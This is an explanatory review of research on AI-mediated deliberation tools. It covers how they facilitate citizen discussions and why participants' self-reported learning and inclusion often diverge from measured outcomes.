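# Do AI-mediated deliberation tools improve participants' reasoning?

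## What the tools do and what better reasoning would mean

An AI-mediated deliberation tool is software that uses automation or a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to prepare, moderate, inform or summarise a deliberation. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question before forming a judgement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, distinguishes deliberation from debate, where people try to win; bargaining, where they trade concessions; dialogue, which aims at understanding rather than a decision; and simply giving opinions, where nobody has to learn or listen first.

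Much organised deliberation takes place in mini-publics. *What's in a Name?* (Unegbu and Dupont, 2026) describes these as groups of randomly or nearly randomly selected citizens who deliberate with experts and advocates under structured facilitation, then report to policymakers and the public. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls are all examples. An authority usually invites a very large number of people by lot, then draws again from those who volunteer, so that the final group roughly mirrors the population.

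A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members are surveyed before and after they deliberate. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts and politicians, and then retake the survey. They don't have to reach agreement. The format is expensive, and Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, give travel, venues and facilitator training as reasons for moving it online.

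### Four jobs for software

At their simplest, the tools manage speaking turns and the agenda. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Gelauff and colleagues describe, gives each speaker 45 seconds, shows everyone the queue, nudges people who have been silent for about three minutes, and lets the group vote to move on.

Other tools question participants individually before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called the AI Reflector, which spends seven minutes asking a person what they know about a policy, what they are only assuming and how an opponent might reason.

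A tool can also add missing arguments or facts to a discussion. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built one that transcribes a conversation live and has a language model speak for stakeholders who are absent. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said it raised perspectives they had not considered, though they found some of its contributions too general.

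Tools can also write the group's statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such tool, the Habermas Machine, at length. The tool takes each member's written opinion, drafts many candidate statements and predicts how each member would rank them. It then returns the winner of that simulated election for criticism and revision.

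Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, arrange similar functions as stages of a workflow (elicitation, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis), but note that real platforms merge and reorder them. A single tool can also perform several of these functions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a facilitator for three-person chats that summarises, prompts quiet members to contribute, and argues for a neglected option when agreement seems to come too fast.

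Another distinction probably matters more for reasoning. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) separates process interventions, such as timekeeping and drawing people out, from content interventions, in which the facilitator contributes its own information or judgements. When software supplies content, the discussion can look richer even though the participants reason no better than before. It is harder to mistake a richer discussion for better reasoning when the tool only asks questions or manages the speaking queue, because the participants supplied all the reasons themselves.

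### Why discussion should help at all

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Mercier and Landemore set out the argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved for use in arguing with other people. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which leaves them open to manipulation. Giving reasons lets speakers support their claims and listeners check them. The theory predicts that people will search mostly for arguments on their own side, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. It also predicts that they will be fairly open to good arguments from others, since listeners gain by taking in sound information.

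When two such people disagree, the bias does little damage because each finds arguments for one side and tests the arguments for the other. A person thinking alone has nobody to do the testing. Thinking about a subject for longer often makes people's attitudes more extreme or makes them overconfident, and the same happens in like-minded groups. Mercier and Landemore therefore set a demanding standard for deliberation, which requires one person to make an argument, another with a different opinion to examine and answer it, and the first to examine the answer. By this standard, two actors who memorize and perform the transcript of a deliberation are not deliberating, even though they say the same words.

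Their evidence is respectable. In one experiment, people estimated the leading causes of death in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third of them beat their best member. Groups did best when their members had initially disagreed most. In another study, people who discussed a political issue with family and friends learned more facts that supported their existing views, but at a deliberative weekend they learned more facts that supported the other side.

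The two authors acknowledge that the prevailing view in social psychology is that groups tend to perform rather poorly. They reply that many of those experiments involve no real reasoning (brainstorming, for example) or have only one viewpoint in the room. This is fair, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always look for a missing condition after a group has failed. The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues is a problem for the theory, because it suggests that disagreement does not help much if people don't share what only they know. Each of the three members started with information that favoured a different candidate, so the disagreement was built in, but only about a third of the groups without a facilitator unanimously chose the right one.

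If the theory is roughly right, software should help most when it gets people to test their reasons against someone who disagrees. Questions put to a person alone should help to the extent that they get that person to argue the other side. The Habermas Machine is harder to judge because its users never spoke to each other in the published experiments. By Mercier and Landemore's standard, they deliberated only if they weighed the reasons in the drafts rather than just checking whether they could accept the wording.

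### Four things "better" can mean

Mercier and Landemore judge deliberation by whether people end up with sounder beliefs. They note that other researchers have judged it by respect, consensus or coherence. Much confusion about these tools comes from switching between these standards, so this section sets out what "better reasoning" could mean.

It might mean more correct knowledge. Participants answer factual questions about the issue before and after, and the researcher counts the right answers.

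Better reasoning might mean more coherent opinions. Someone who wants lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit, but can't explain how the three fit together, has a problem that a quiz won't detect. For individuals, researchers measure attitude constraint, the degree to which a person's opinions on related questions are consistent. For groups, they use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which scores how well agreement on reasons matches agreement on policy preferences.

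Better reasoning might mean better arguments, judged by what people say to each other rather than what they end up believing. Human coders, or more recently language models, score each contribution in a transcript using a scheme such as the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which covers justification, respect and constructiveness.

Better reasoning might also mean more accurate judgements, which can be measured only when a question has a right answer. To test accuracy, psychologists use hidden profiles, tasks whose answer a group can find only by pooling facts that different members hold. In the hiring experiment, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly without a facilitator. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Political questions seldom have a known right answer. Mercier and Landemore doubt that anyone will ever know for certain whether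 the bank bailouts of 2008 were the right decision. The cleanest evidence on accuracy therefore comes from tasks about invented candidates and cities, and how far it applies to a citizens' assembly is a matter of judgement.

These four can change independently. A person can learn new facts without their policy views becoming more coherent, and coherent views can rest on a false premise. Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups choose a host city for a sporting event. Their AI facilitator brought more information into the discussion but had no significant effect on which city the groups chose.

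Satisfaction, agreement and self-reported learning are not on the list, although studies of these tools often report them. Enríquez and colleagues point out that users may prefer validation to challenge and simplification to nuance, so a tool could earn high ratings by sparing them both challenge and nuance. Agreement is also ambiguous. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) notes that people may endorse an AI-written consensus statement because they have integrated each other's perspectives or because the wording is acceptable enough, and that an approval rating looks the same in both cases.

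Participants' ratings of their own understanding can even move in the wrong direction. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who spent seven minutes writing answers to reflective questions rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who spent the same time watching an irrelevant video. The writers had probably noticed some gaps in what they knew.

### During the discussion and afterwards

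Decades before ChatGPT, Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* distinguished effects *with* a computer from effects *of* one. The first are improvements in a person's performance while they use the computer, and the second are any changes in the person that last after they stop.

Most studies of deliberation tools measure effects "with" the tool, meaning how people reason while using it. The facilitated hiring groups made better decisions while the facilitator was in the chat, but this doesn't show that the same three people would pool their information better at their next meeting without it. The AI Reflector is a partial exception. Participants finish using the chatbot before the group discussion starts, so any improvement in the discussion lasts beyond the tool's use, though only by minutes.

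A tool can improve people's performance while they use it and worsen their performance afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results while people had it, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that help raised performance at the time but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. In both studies, the assistant could do part of the task for people. A moderator that never offers an answer may well have different effects, but researchers would have to test people without it afterwards to find out.

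### Compared with what?

Before the 2011 deliberative poll on Korean unification, 53 per cent of participants thought that South Korea should possess nuclear weapons. Afterwards, 34 per cent did. A before-and-after comparison like this can't show why their answers changed, because the participants had read briefing materials, questioned experts, talked to strangers, perhaps followed the news more closely than usual, and answered the same questions twice.

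A control group is a set of similar people who take the same surveys at the same times but do not receive whatever is being tested. Suppose participants go from 50 to 62 per cent correct on a quiz while the control group goes from 50 to 55. The best estimate of the effect is 7 points, which is the participants' 12-point gain minus the control group's 5. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a weekend of policy discussion may be more ready than others to learn from it. Gelauff and colleagues mention a design that avoids this problem, in which two groups deliberate on different topics and each serves as the control for the other.

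Li and his co-authors' experiment shows how, without a control group, a change in opinion could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. From the first survey to the last, people who had talked to the chatbot moved 0.73 points on average on a seven-point opinion scale, while people who had watched the irrelevant video moved 0.79. Everyone had also taken part in a group discussion between the two surveys.

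Even with a control group, the result depends on what the control group does.

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference then includes |
|---|---|
| No discussion | Everything at once: materials, talk, moderation and software |
| The same reading, but no discussion | The talk and whatever runs it, without the materials |
| Discussion with no facilitator | Having this help rather than none |
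| A fixed written prompt, then discussion | What the software adds by responding to the person |
| Discussion with a human facilitator | The software set against that particular human |

Studies of deliberation without AI have used reading-only groups to test what discussion adds. Mercier and Landemore report that people who get the same information but do not discuss it change their attitudes much less, or not at all. They concede that the finding does not show that attitude changes after discussion are improvements, and that it cannot separate the effect of the arguments people exchange from the effect of the facts they pass on while arguing.

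A fixed written prompt is probably the most informative comparison for testing a claim about AI, and among the cheapest to run. Li's team included one whose questions mirrored the chatbot's, so the difference between those two conditions reflects the back-and-forth rather than the act of reflecting. Alsobay's team showed some groups a single message urging everyone to share what they knew. Córdova's team compared their facilitator only with no facilitator, reasoning that most groups have none. That comparison answers a sensible practical question, but it doesn't show whether a sentence of advice at the top of the screen would have worked as well.

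Comparisons with human facilitators are hard to interpret. In Alsobay's experiment, the human facilitator was a sixth recruit from the same online pool as the participants, not one of the professionals who, according to the same paper, typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. A tie can also have more than one explanation. Gelauff and his co-authors cite a Finnish trial that found similar opinion shifts whether people met in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the automated platform. The software may have matched the moderators, or moderation may have made little difference. Only another group with no moderation could show which.

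Studies usually report the size of such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. If people who used a tool average 13 out of 20 on a quiz, the comparison group averages 12, and the standard deviation in both groups is 4, then d = (13 − 12) / 4 = 0.25. With a standard deviation of 2, the same one-point gap would give 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

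In Li's experiment, the groups that had used the AI Reflector scored higher on discourse quality than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the written-prompt groups (d = 0.27). According to the paper, the larger figure means that 61.8 per cent of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Although d has no units, its values in different studies don't necessarily measure the same thing. A d of 0.3 on a transcript score and a d of 0.3 on a knowledge test are differences of the same standardised size in two different outcomes.

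## How well participants' reports of learning match tests

Organisers usually end a deliberation with an exit survey, in which participants rate how far they agree with statements about the deliberation. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026) used nine such statements to measure learning. After voting on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, participants rated statements such as "This exercise has taught me something about raising the minimum wage". *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale et al., 2026) asked students whether they now had "a better sense of how people think about this issue". *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain et al., 2026) asked people in small online groups whether they had "felt heard and understood".

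It is reasonable to ask participants whether they learned something, but their answers are not scored as right or wrong. A person can strongly agree that an exercise taught them something about the minimum wage without being able to say what.

The answers to Fulay's nine statements, three on each of three topics, also resemble each other more than one would expect. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions move together, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, which implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between any two of the nine. Someone who had learned a lot about the minimum wage but little about hiring foreign workers should have answered differently on the two topics, and evidently few people did. It seems likelier that participants were rating the exercise as a whole than that each of them learned about the same amount on every topic.

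### What else moves the answers

Enjoyment may explain why participants' reports of learning don't always match their test results. People who enjoyed a session are inclined to call it worthwhile, and they may do so by saying they learned a lot. Some researchers combine enjoyment and learning in a single measure. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, calculated a "feeling of learning" score from four items: how much students enjoyed the session, how much they thought they had learned, how effective they found the instructor, and whether they wanted all their courses taught that way.

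Politeness probably inflates reports of learning too, although this is plausible rather than measured. Participants often know that the people asking the questions built the tool. All nine of Fulay's learning statements are worded so that agreement is the flattering answer, so a person who tends to agree with everything would appear to have learned a lot. A control group removes only part of this problem, because people who spent half an hour with an elaborate interface have more reason to be polite than people who just voted.

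People who easily follow a fluent explanation may also wrongly assume that they could reproduce it. This is a particular worry with language models, which write fluently about almost anything, and it is related to people's overconfidence about their own explanations.

A person's standard for what counts as understanding may change as well. Suppose someone thinks of pension reform as a question about the retirement age and rates her understanding at 5 out of 7. After two days of discussion, she knows about contribution rates and about people who never had a stable job, and she has noticed how many questions she can't answer. She now rates her understanding at 4, even though she knows more, because she expects more of a 7. Something like this may have happened to the people in Li's experiment who rated their understanding lower after writing reflective answers.

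Asking participants "How much more do you understand now?" avoids comparing two ratings made by different standards, but it requires them to remember how much they knew at the start. Someone who assumes that a weekend of discussion taught them something could easily underestimate what they knew before.

### Evidence from classrooms and training courses

Most research comparing self-reported learning with test results comes from education and workplace training. In the meta-analysis *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) found that learners' assessments of their own knowledge were only moderately related to what tests showed they had learned, and more strongly related to their motivation and satisfaction. Nearly a third of the evaluation studies they examined had treated self-assessment as evidence of learning, and they recommended giving it a more limited role.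 Brown, Sitzmann and Bauer (2010) responded to criticism of the article in *Self-Assessment One More Time*, published in the same issue.

Meta-analyses of related questions give an idea of how closely self-reports match test results. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. *How smart do you think you are*, which covers 41 studies, found a correlation of 0.33 between people's estimates of their own cognitive ability and their test results. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a higher correlation of 0.466 for language skills, based on 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants.

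In both meta-analyses, the correlation depended on how researchers asked. People estimated their cognitive ability more accurately when they compared themselves with a clearly specified group. In the language studies, it mattered whether learners had criteria for judging themselves and training in doing so. Exit surveys might therefore be more accurate if they use specific statements such as "I could explain the main argument against this proposal" rather than "I feel more informed". But people in both sets of studies rated their ability, whereas participants in an exit survey on learning rate their improvement. Someone can judge quite accurately how well they speak French and still have little idea how much of it they learned in last month's lessons.

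Correlations describe differences between individuals, but a person choosing a deliberation tool usually wants to know whether people learn more with tool A or tool B. The best-known result on this kind of comparison is discouraging. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses at Harvard to two groups. One group heard lectures from experienced and highly rated instructors. The other had active instruction, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening. Both groups received identical content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade students that either method was better.

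The students in the active classes learned more than those who listened to lectures. They thought they had learned something, but they rated their learning lower than the lecture students did. Anyone who used an exit survey to choose between the two methods would have picked the one that taught less. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, a summary for general readers, Deslauriers and McCarty warn about fluent lectures and advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning.

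*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in course surveys. In classes with little group activity, 77 per cent of students agreed with "I feel like I learned a great deal in the course", against 67.5 per cent in classes with a lot of it. This is only an association, since the classes may have differed in other ways. The medical students in the randomised trial, by contrast, felt that they had learned more in the active session. One suggested explanation is that they were further on in their education and better at judging their own learning. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop with 39 students. The more active version was associated with higher knowledge and more confidence, but not with higher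 satisfaction.

Participants' ratings of their own learning aren't consistently too high or too low, so there is no standard correction, such as lowering every rating by a third.

If the result of the physics experiment carries over to deliberation tools, participants will overestimate how much they learn from tools that explain things to them and underestimate how much they learn from tools that make them argue. Arguing with someone who disagrees is hard and often uncomfortable, rather like the active class, while reading a clear summary of both sides is more like the polished lecture. The classroom evidence doesn't show that the result carries over, and adults at a citizens' assembly may be more like the medical students than the physics students. Testing this would only require adding a quiz to the usual survey.

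### What a correlation of 0.3 means in practice

The meta-analyses suggest that 0.3 is a realistic correlation between reported and measured learning, although none of them measured it for deliberation. Suppose that 200 people attend a deliberation, take a test before and after, and then rate how much they learned. If the ratings and test gains follow a bivariate normal distribution (roughly, each has a bell-shaped curve, and the relationship between them is a straight line with scatter around it), then about 60 of the 100 people who report the most learning would be among the 100 who gained the most. If the ratings were unrelated to the gains, about 50 would be.

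About 60. Coin flips would give 50.

The calculation takes a few steps. Put the ratings and the gains on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.3, each person's gain is then

gain = 0.3 × rating + 0.954 × everything else,

where "everything else" is unrelated to the rating, and 0.954 is the square root of 1 − 0.3². Plot each person with their rating on one axis and "everything else" on the other, and the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The people with above-average ratings fill half of it, or 180 degrees. Those who are above average on both rating and gain fill a wedge of 90° + arcsin(0.3), which is about 107.5 degrees. Dividing 107.5 by 180 gives 59.7 per cent.

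The same formula works for other correlations:

| Correlation between reports and gains | Share of the top half on reports who are also in the top half on gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.47 | 65% |
| 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Even if the correlation were as high as in the language studies, about a third of the people who report the most learning would be in the bottom half of actual gains. A rating is close to useless for estimating one person's gain. If the rating is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of the gain is 0.3 standard deviations above average, and the range of likely gains is less than 5 per cent narrower than it would be without the rating.

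Self-reports averaged over many people can match test results better than one person's report does, because individual errors partly cancel out. But enjoyment, politeness and a fluent presenter bias a whole group's reports in the same direction, and adding participants doesn't remove this bias.

### Reported learning and unchanged votes

Fulay and colleagues tested an interview and a visualisation. In the 45-minute spoken interview, an AI asked people about their lives and their views on work policy. The visualisation placed earlier interviewees on a line according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support a proposal, and participants could click on them to hear them talk. The researchers assigned 181 people to the interview, the visualisation, both or neither. Everyone voted and saw a result.

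People who saw the visualisation reported learning much more about the topics than people who did not see it (0.93 standard deviations). They were also somewhat more likely to say that their beliefs had changed (0.32 standard deviations, p = 0.08). But when the researchers compared support for the three policies before and after, they found no meaningful effect (0.10 standard deviations, p = 0.32).

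People who reported learning something may have been right. Several of the statements were about understanding why other people disagree, and a person can understand an opponent's view and still disagree with it. One participant said much the same in an interview after the experiment. People with the visualisation also had something to learn from, since they heard about six minutes of recordings on average, while people without it saw nothing about anyone else.

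The average might also have stayed the same because opposite shifts cancelled out. The researchers arranged for every participant to see the vote go against them, and they picked the people in the visualisation to match. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it, and opponents saw a crowd that leaned in favour. If both sides had shifted half a point towards the crowd they saw, support would have fallen among supporters and risen among opponents, and with camps of similar size the average would not have moved. The unchanged average therefore doesn't show that people were wrong to say their beliefs had changed. Testing that would require comparing how far each person moved, regardless of direction.

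The results for the AI interview are harder to reconcile with the idea that people were reporting what they had learned. The interview was meant to draw out people's own experiences and beliefs, yet those who took it without seeing the visualisation reported more learning about the topics than those who did neither, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also felt more informed about why people have different beliefs on the minimum wage, by about one point on what was probably a seven-point scale, although they had heard only from the interviewer. The interviewer was allowed to mention possible downsides of a $30 minimum wage, such as higher prices, if a person couldn't think of any, but reported learning rose about as much on the other two topics.

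Fulay and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt they were learning because they were reflecting on their own beliefs. That is plausible, and clarifying one's views is arguably useful, but it is a different benefit from learning about the minimum wage. The survey did not distinguish between the two.

On the published estimates, people who had both the interview and the visualisation reported about 0.68 standard deviations more learning than people who had neither. That is less than the 0.93 for people who had only the visualisation. The researchers guess that people who had given an interview felt more invested and reacted more negatively when the decision went against them. If this is right, disappointment with a vote lowered people's reports of how much they had learned.

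Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived understanding only, and recommend more direct measures for future work.

### Feeling included and being included

The experiments by Parisi and colleagues show a similar problem with inclusion. In groups of three, 879 people used text chat to decide how to divide real donations among charities. Each group did this three times, with three different charities and five minutes of discussion each time, and every member wrote down a preferred split before and after each discussion. The researchers scored consensus from 0 to 100 based on how similar the three members' splits were.

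In the larger experiment, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a language model that mainly summarised, and one with a language model that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus, though there may have been little room for improvement, as the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and the difference was highly significant.

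Consensus isn't a measure of reasoning, so this alone doesn't show that participants misjudged anything. Their comments about inclusion are better evidence that they did. When asked to explain their choice, 90 people who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 who preferred the other one mentioned inclusivity, with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard". But the balance of contributions hardly changed. The variance in the number of messages per person within a group, which is zero when everyone writes equally often, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the other facilitator. Participants wrote about one message fewer per round when a facilitator was present.

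Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little strong, because a shy person who writes one message and then sees it in the summary has arguably gained something that a message count doesn't measure. But participants also rated how heard they felt on a five-point scale immediately after each round, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of them. So the respondents who later praised the facilitators for making sure that everyone was heard had not, on average, felt any more heard at the time. They may have chosen the facilitated round for some other reason, such as novelty or a sense of order, and cited inclusion because it seemed a respectable reason to give.

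The smaller experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators, and again participants' preferences didn't match their experience of the discussion. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote about two messages per round, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini wrote five or six. Participants liked Haiku least and gave it 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion more productive, compared with 4.1 and 4.2 for the other two. Yet with Haiku they wrote slightly more themselves and felt slightly more heard (4.3, compared with 4.1 for each of the others), though the difference in feeling heard may be due to chance. Facilitators that visibly did more seem to have received higher ratings.

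When participants praised the facilitator that stepped in, they most often said that it asked productive questions, and one said that these "prompted us to think deeper". The researchers counted words such as "because", "therefore" and "since" in the participants' messages and found similar rates however they had prompted the facilitator. This is a crude measure, since the list also includes "so" and "think", and people can reason better without using more of these words. Still, the participants' own reports are the only evidence here that the questions deepened their thinking.

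Exit surveys miss effects that participants cannot detect. Groups with a facilitator gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less of the money than groups without one, depending on the facilitator. From reading transcripts, the researchers think the facilitators made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. This finding was exploratory. Participants in the facilitated groups could not have reported the shift, because they did not experience the discussion their group would have had without a facilitator.

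### A case where reports and behaviour agreed

Self-reports are sometimes consistent with other measures. Ravi and colleagues built Agora, a system in which users try to write a policy that as many people as possible would support. A language model predicts how each real interviewee would react to the draft, and the user revises it. The researchers randomly assigned 44 university students to one of two versions. In the full version, students could click on the interviewees and listen to them explain their views. In the other, they saw only the distribution of predicted support.

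Students with the full version rated their understanding of others higher, at 5.60 against 4.72 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.82). They also gave higher ratings for problem-solving, interest, feedback and weighing arguments in their own minds, but with so few students these differences were not statistically significant.

Ravi and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rate each draft policy for how specific it was, how well it justified its position and whether it acknowledged other perspectives. They first checked on 12 drafts that the model's scores agreed closely with those of human coders. Students with the full version averaged 0.59 out of 1 for acknowledging other perspectives, and the others averaged 0.31. The differences in specificity (1.68 against 1.57, out of 3) and justification (0.54 against 0.46, out of 2) were not significant.

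Students' self-reports matched where their scores improved. Students who said they understood others better also wrote policies that took more account of others. Justification, the score closest to reasoning in the ordinary sense, did not reliably improve.

This result is encouraging, but less so than it looks. Among other things, the survey asked students whether they understood how the interviewees' opinions and experiences had informed their responses. The comparison group had never heard about those experiences, so a lower rating from them mostly reflects what they were shown. Mentioning another perspective in a draft is also easier than understanding it, especially when students have just heard it and the most popular policies earn a $50 bonus. Asking students to predict the objections of an interviewee they had not yet heard would have tested their understanding more directly. The questionnaires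 also had students list the benefits and drawbacks of each policy before and after the task, but the published results don't compare those lists, so they don't show whether students could name more considerations afterward.

A participant's specific account of what they did can be better evidence than their rating of how much they feel they gained, particularly when the account is unflattering. Some of the best evidence in the study comes from an interview in which a student in the comparison group described "trying to convolute the statement" to win support instead of considering more points of view. The predicted support scores could not have shown this, because both groups ended at about the same level, 70 to 75 per cent.

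### Ratings that change with the label

People's ratings of a deliberation's quality can shift even when they haven't taken part in one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarising content or checking facts, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated five statements about quality, including "I trust this process" and one about whether the process would make it easy to find the best policy.

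Respondents rated quality 0.29 points lower and their willingness to take part 0.30 points lower when the description attributed the task to AI. The two researchers call this the AI penalty. It is modest, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations for both measures, but about as large as many of the effects that studies of deliberation tools report. People who saw many benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no penalty. Respondents were especially wary of AI for tasks like summarising and organising arguments, which researchers tend to regard as its most promising uses, and less wary of it for fact-checking.

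Because the respondents only read descriptions, the experiment doesn't show how people rate a tool they have used. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch contrast their result with the favourable ratings people gave the Habermas Machine after trying it, and say that experience may make people more supportive. But the experiment does show that people's ratings of deliberative quality partly reflect their views of AI in general. Exit surveys from AI-facilitated and human-facilitated groups are therefore hard to compare when participants know which kind of facilitator they had. A researcher could avoid this problem by varying what participants believe about the facilitator separately from whether it is really an AI or a human, though that would involve deceiving some of them.

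The penalty could also make exit survey results too favorable. If people who distrust AI are less willing to sign up for an AI-supported deliberation, the survey respondents will disproportionately be people who already liked the idea.

### What self-reports are good evidence of

Defenders of exit surveys can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that learning is not the only purpose of deliberation. Fulay and colleagues built their system around losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. They argue that this depends less on the outcome than on whether people think the process was fair. If so, researchers need to measure what people think, and asking them is the obvious way to do it. If a participant says she did not feel respected, a transcript showing that everyone was courteous to her does not prove her wrong.

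Survey results should be taken at face value when the questions are about participants' experience. People who had taken Fulay's AI interview agreed much more strongly, by about two points, that they had felt heard. Feeling heard matters to people whether or not they learned anything.

Willingness to return differs slightly from the other self-reports because it is a prediction. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that income and education made no significant difference to people's stated interest in deliberating. They suspect that scarce money and time matter only when people have to spend them. Inviting participants back and counting how many come would be a better way for organisers to find out whether they will return.

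Participants can also feel that a process is fair when it isn't. In Fulay's experiment, the visualisation increased trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations. People who had seen it were more likely to say that they trusted the legitimacy of the votes and that the votes were well informed. But there was no genuine majority decision to trust, because the researchers had fixed every result and chosen the displayed interviewees to match. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, and participants were presumably sincere. Their reports are good evidence that the display made the process feel legitimate, but they would have reported just as much trust if an organiser had rigged the vote in bad faith.

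## The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). It is therefore not very surprising that some people in Li's experiment rated their understanding of a policy lower after writing about it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on exit surveys, because explaining a policy can lower people's ratings without reducing their understanding.

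### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article on the illusion, the procedure then went like this:

1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, linking the steps as causes and effects.
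3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the original scale.

In several variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding higher before writing an explanation than afterwards. Training them to use the scale makes them less likely to change their standard between the two ratings.

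People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), probably because gaps in knowledge of mechanisms are harder to notice. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Mongolia finds out at once whether they know it, but someone thinking about a zipper can picture the teeth and slider and remember using one without noticing that they can't explain how it works.

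*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a related explanation, in which people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how it uses radio waves. People rate their understanding lower when the wording makes it clear that the question is about the mechanism.

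People are probably especially prone to the illusion when they think about public policies, which are complicated mechanisms with familiar names. People who follow the news have heard of cap and trade and can probably say which politicians like it. They would find it harder to explain how a limit on total emissions and a market in permits would change what a power station burns.

The illusion has held up well for everyday devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three studies with 607 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data.

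Part of the fall in ratings seems to be a general loss of confidence, rather than a response to particular gaps people notice when they try to explain something. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* describes six preregistered experiments in which explaining one thing, such as a zipper, consistently lowered participants' ratings of their knowledge of something unrelated, such as how snow forms.

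### Explaining how a policy works

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure to politics. They recruited 198 Americans online and had them rate their understanding of six policies, including a national flat tax, merit pay for teachers and unilateral sanctions on Iran. Participants then explained in detail how two of the policies work, and rated their understanding again after each explanation.

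Having to explain a policy lowered people's confidence slightly, with the average rating falling from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Judging by the published standard errors, that is a drop of about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the gap of 0.20 between Li's writers and the people who watched a video.

Fernbach and colleagues were more interested in how people's opinions changed. They measured extremity as distance from the middle of a seven-point scale of support, from 0 for someone undecided to 3 for someone strongly for or against a policy. Average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, though it barely changed for merit pay and for raising the retirement age. The researchers worried that people who had just written a weak explanation might feel obliged to tone down an opinion they had already given, so they had a second group state their positions only after explaining. This group averaged 1.19,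 lower than the first group's initial 1.41.

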